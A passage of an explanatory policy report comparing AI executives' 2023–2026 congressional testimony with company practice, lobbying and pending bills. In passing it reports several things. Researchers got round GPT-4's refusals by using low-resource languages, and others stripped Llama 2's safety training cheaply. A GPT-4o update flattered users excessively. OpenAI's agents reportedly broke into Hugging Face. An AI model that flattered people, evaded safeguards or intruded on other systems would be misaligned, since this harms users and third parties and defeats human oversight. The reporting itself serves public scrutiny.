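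A December 2024 *Wall Street Journal* report fits less well with Altman's testimony. It described a mid-2023 training run that also tested a design for Orion, the project OpenAI then regarded as GPT-5. If the report is right, OpenAI was at least doing a trial run within weeks of the hearing. Altman's defenders could reply that a trial run is not the same as training the model itself, and that OpenAI eventually released Orion as GPT-4.5. The model it sold as GPT-5 appeared in August 2025.

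OpenAI could choose which model to call GPT-5, so its assurance about "what will be GPT-5" was weak in any case. Hawley could have learned more by asking whether the company planned to train any model larger than GPT-4. Only OpenAI's internal records could show what it was planning in May 2023, so the part of the statement about its plans remains unverified.

### Testing before release

Altman told the senators that before releasing any new system, OpenAI "conducts extensive testing" and brings in outside experts for "detailed reviews and independent audits". In his written statement, he made the more modest claim that outside experts gave "feedback". Both times he cited GPT-4, which OpenAI had tested for more than six months. Outsiders did take part, including the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that examined whether GPT-4 could act on its own.

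Altman also wrote that GPT-4 refused requests for forbidden content more than 99 per cent of the time. In October 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues at Brown University tested something close to this claim by sending 520 harmful requests to GPT-4. Fewer than 1 per cent got through in English. When the researchers translated the requests into languages with little text online, such as Zulu, 79 per cent got through in at least one of them. Altman's figure was accurate for straightforward requests in English but far too high for someone trying to get round the safeguards.

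Altman's claim about testing is weakest in its use of the word "any." In late 2022 Microsoft had tried an early version of GPT-4 on some users of its Bing search engine in India, without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. When *The New York Times* reported this in June 2024, Microsoft first denied that the trial had used GPT-4, then confirmed it. The trial was small, and Microsoft ran it, but it took place before Altman testified. Fortune (2023) had already criticized OpenAI on the day of the hearing for letting Microsoft put a less safe version of GPT-4 into Bing's chatbot than the one OpenAI used itself.

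Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified under oath about a separate incident. She said Altman had told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board, and that she did not believe him (Dupré, 2026, in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). Molo listed Murati among the witnesses who called Altman untruthful, and he said he disagreed with their assessments.

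Later releases can only show whether the practice continued. According to *The Washington Post*, OpenAI compressed the safety tests for GPT-4o into about a week in May 2024. The company said it had not cut corners, though it admitted the launch had been stressful for staff. In April 2025 it withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users excessively. Some expert testers had said before release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because other tests looked good. OpenAI has tested its major models before launch, and in December 2024 British and American government institutes published results of their own tests of o1. Its record supports the general claim, but not that the claim holds for "any new system".

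### What the insiders alleged

William Saunders (2024), who had worked at OpenAI for three years, told the Judiciary subcommittee in September 2024 that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers there could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. Altman had promised "strict internal security controls" and measures against theft by insiders in his written statement.

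OpenAI has never published an audit that would settle which man was right. Saunders has some support from a July 2024 report in *The New York Times* that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messages early in 2023, and that executives told staff that April but not the public. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models, and the company said it had dealt with the incident and informed its board. Altman did not mention the hack when he testified a few weeks after executives told staff. Saunders' account is more persuasive than a general assurance because it is specific and he had first-hand knowledge, but nobody has independently confirmed it.

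His claim about OpenAI's team for controlling AI more intelligent than people was better supported. He said the team no longer existed because its leaders had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. In July 2023 OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, wrote when he left in May 2024 that the team had been short of computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI did not deny that the separate team was gone, and said it had merged the work into other teams.

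Toner told the senators that her time on the board had taught her how fragile internal safeguards are when money is at stake. OpenAI answered her criticisms by citing a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which concluded in March 2024 that the board had not dismissed Altman over product safety or security. OpenAI published only a summary of the review. The review doesn't contradict Toner's main complaint, that the directors could not trust what Altman told them.

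Margaret Mitchell and David Evan Harris had left other companies. Mitchell had co-led Google's AI ethics team until Google dismissed her in 2021, saying she had broken its rules by moving files out of the company. She had been investigating its treatment of her colleague Timnit Gebru. In her evidence, she mostly made proposals and made few allegations that could be checked. Harris, who had worked on responsible AI at Meta, warned the committee not to rely on companies to regulate themselves. Ten months earlier, Meta had broken up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the staff to its generative AI products, where it said the work would continue.

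Senators might have heard from more insiders if companies had made it easier for them to speak. Until May 2024, departing OpenAI staff who refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company risked losing shares they had already earned. After the news site Vox exposed the terms, Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about them, and OpenAI released former employees from the promise.

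### Assurances from other companies

Montgomery's claim that IBM had a senior official for AI ethics and a central ethics board was the easiest to confirm, since both existed and she chaired the board. Their existence doesn't show how often the board stopped a project.

Mark Zuckerberg's statement to Schumer's first closed forum described people inside and outside Meta looking for faults in its models before release. Meta's paper on Llama 2 reports that more than 350 people did this. Meta did test the model, but anyone could download it, so the testing gave little protection against users who wanted to remove the safeguards. In October 2023, researchers at Palisade Research showed that they could strip out the model's safety training for less than $200.

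Amodei told senators in July 2023 that Anthropic had built protections into its models, which was accurate at the time. Two months later, the company published a policy under which it would not train more powerful models unless it could show that its safety measures were adequate. It tightened its protections for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, but in February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause training unilaterally, arguing that a pause by one developer would leave the field to less careful ones. The reversal shows that a voluntary promise can lapse when competitors are moving faster.

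Google and Google DeepMind gave their most checkable assurances outside legislative hearings. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google, like its main rivals, agreed to be open about how it tested for severe risks. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short first safety report three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking that commitment. The company said it was meeting its commitments and had given the model to the British government's AI Security Institute, though only after the release.

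### From licences to "disastrous"

We give no verdict on companies' requests for rules, but comparing them with what the same companies requested later helps a legislator judge how far to rely on a company's support for regulation.

When Kennedy asked Altman for specific reforms in 2023, Altman's first proposal was "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that existing models did not need licences and that he had in mind systems approaching AGI. When Senator Jon Ossoff pressed him on where to draw the line, he suggested models that could change people's beliefs or behaviour, and models that could help create new biological agents. He wanted small companies and open-source developers to be exempt.

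Two years later, Sam Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval in advance would be "disastrous" (Tech Brew, 2025, *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate*). He now wanted regulation that "does not slow us down", and Goldman's *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S* (2025) noted that his testimony hardly mentioned safety. He returned to Congress in June 2026 to argue against requiring approval before release and for more funding for the Commerce Department's AI testing (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*).

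Altman has a reasonable defence. DeepSeek had shown in January 2025 how close Chinese developers were to American ones, and delays from licensing might have helped them more than the public. Licensing a few extremely powerful systems is also narrower than requiring government approval for models in general, and he never stopped supporting tests. Zvi Mowshowitz was less flattering in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, writing that Altman was representing his business and trying to "fit in with the vibes" under a new administration.

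The trouble with the defence is that Altman stopped asking for licensing at about the time models were approaching the thresholds for it that he had given Ossoff. Two months after he called approval disastrous, OpenAI decided that ChatGPT agent needed biological safeguards. Experiments had also shown chatbots shifting voters' preferences.

In 2023 Marcus told the senators that Altman's sincerity about his fears was "very apparent" to someone sitting next to him. In his 2024 article he wrote that he had come to think he and the senators had been played. Marcus's main evidence was that Altman supported regulation in public while OpenAI worked to weaken it in private.

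### What companies lobbied for

OpenAI was lobbying in Brussels before Altman testified to the Senate. In 2022 it sent EU officials a paper, which *TIME* later published, arguing that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system and that the AI Act should not treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default. Eight days after telling senators he would welcome a licensing agency, Altman said in London that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the Act. He withdrew the remark within two days. Wanting licences for future models is consistent with wanting light rules for current ones, but senators heard much more about the licences.

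California's SB 1047 was the clearest test of whether AI companies would support regulation. The bill, which the state legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and allowed the state to sue over serious harm. OpenAI opposed it, saying that such rules should be federal. Saunders and another former employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote of Altman that "when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it". Meta and Google also opposed the bill. Anthropic objected to the first version, won amendments and then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

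A year later Anthropic endorsed a milder California bill, SB 53, which became law and requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. It also opposed a proposal in Congress for a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and in February 2026 it gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Of the companies whose executives asked Congress for binding rules in 2023, Anthropic has stayed closest to its testimony, though it resisted parts of SB 1047 that resembled what Amodei had seemed to want.

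Brad Smith told senators in September 2023 that licensing was indispensable for some high-risk uses, and he praised Blumenthal and Hawley's plan for an independent oversight body. In May 2025 he testified with Altman at the Commerce Committee hearing. According to the account on Hendrix's site, the four executives there argued for a hands-off approach. The *Financial Times* reported the following month that lobbyists for Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta were pressing for the ten-year ban on state rules, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1.

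IBM's position changed least, because it had asked for the least regulation. Montgomery wanted rules for particular uses of AI and told Senator Lindsey Graham that she did not think a new agency was needed. When he asked about licences, she said "some of them potentially, yes". By that September, IBM was urging US policymakers not to license AI. The company later backed the AI Alliance, an industry group that it had founded with Meta and that opposed SB 1047.

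In London the main question was whether governments would get access to new models before release. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading companies agreed that governments should be able to test them at that stage. *Politico* reported the following April that only Google DeepMind had given Britain's AI Safety Institute any pre-release access, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called pre-release testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Anthropic and OpenAI had both allowed it by the end of 2024, but Britain has still not made it compulsory.

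OpenAI's position on state laws has kept changing. According to critics writing for Tech Policy Press, it lobbied the White House to override them, then published a policy paper in 2026 that said state efforts on safeguards should continue. In June 2026, Semafor reported that the company wanted key states to pass identical laws, which would in effect create a national system without an act of Congress.

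### The bills of December 2026

The US government already has some say over AI model releases, even without a licensing law. In June 2026 President Trump asked companies to give 30 days' notice of powerful new models, and the government later delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*.

Three major proposals described in Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) are now before Congress, but none is law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act are bills, and the SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft.

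| Request to Congress | Who made it | The proposals of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government permission for the most powerful models | Altman and Smith in 2023 | The MONITOR Act would require approval before release; all three would let the government block dangerous models |
| Tests by people outside the company | Altman and Amodei in 2023 | All three would set up evaluations; the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies |
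| Rules for particular uses, with no new agency | Montgomery in 2023 | All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department |
| Government testing without approvals | Altman in 2026 | None would stop at testing |
| One set of rules nationwide | OpenAI in 2025 and 2026 | None would override stronger state laws |

The proposals are closer to what Altman requested in 2023 than to what he requests now. Trahan has been comparing his earlier and current requests for some time. After OpenAI staff complained of recklessness in June 2024, Warren and Trahan wrote to Altman, quoting his testimony that it was "vital" for AI companies to test their models before release.

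Marcus asked in 2023 for something like drug regulation, in which a developer would have to make a case that its product was safe before selling it widely. No law requires this, but OpenAI began writing such safety cases for itself in the autumn of 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face.
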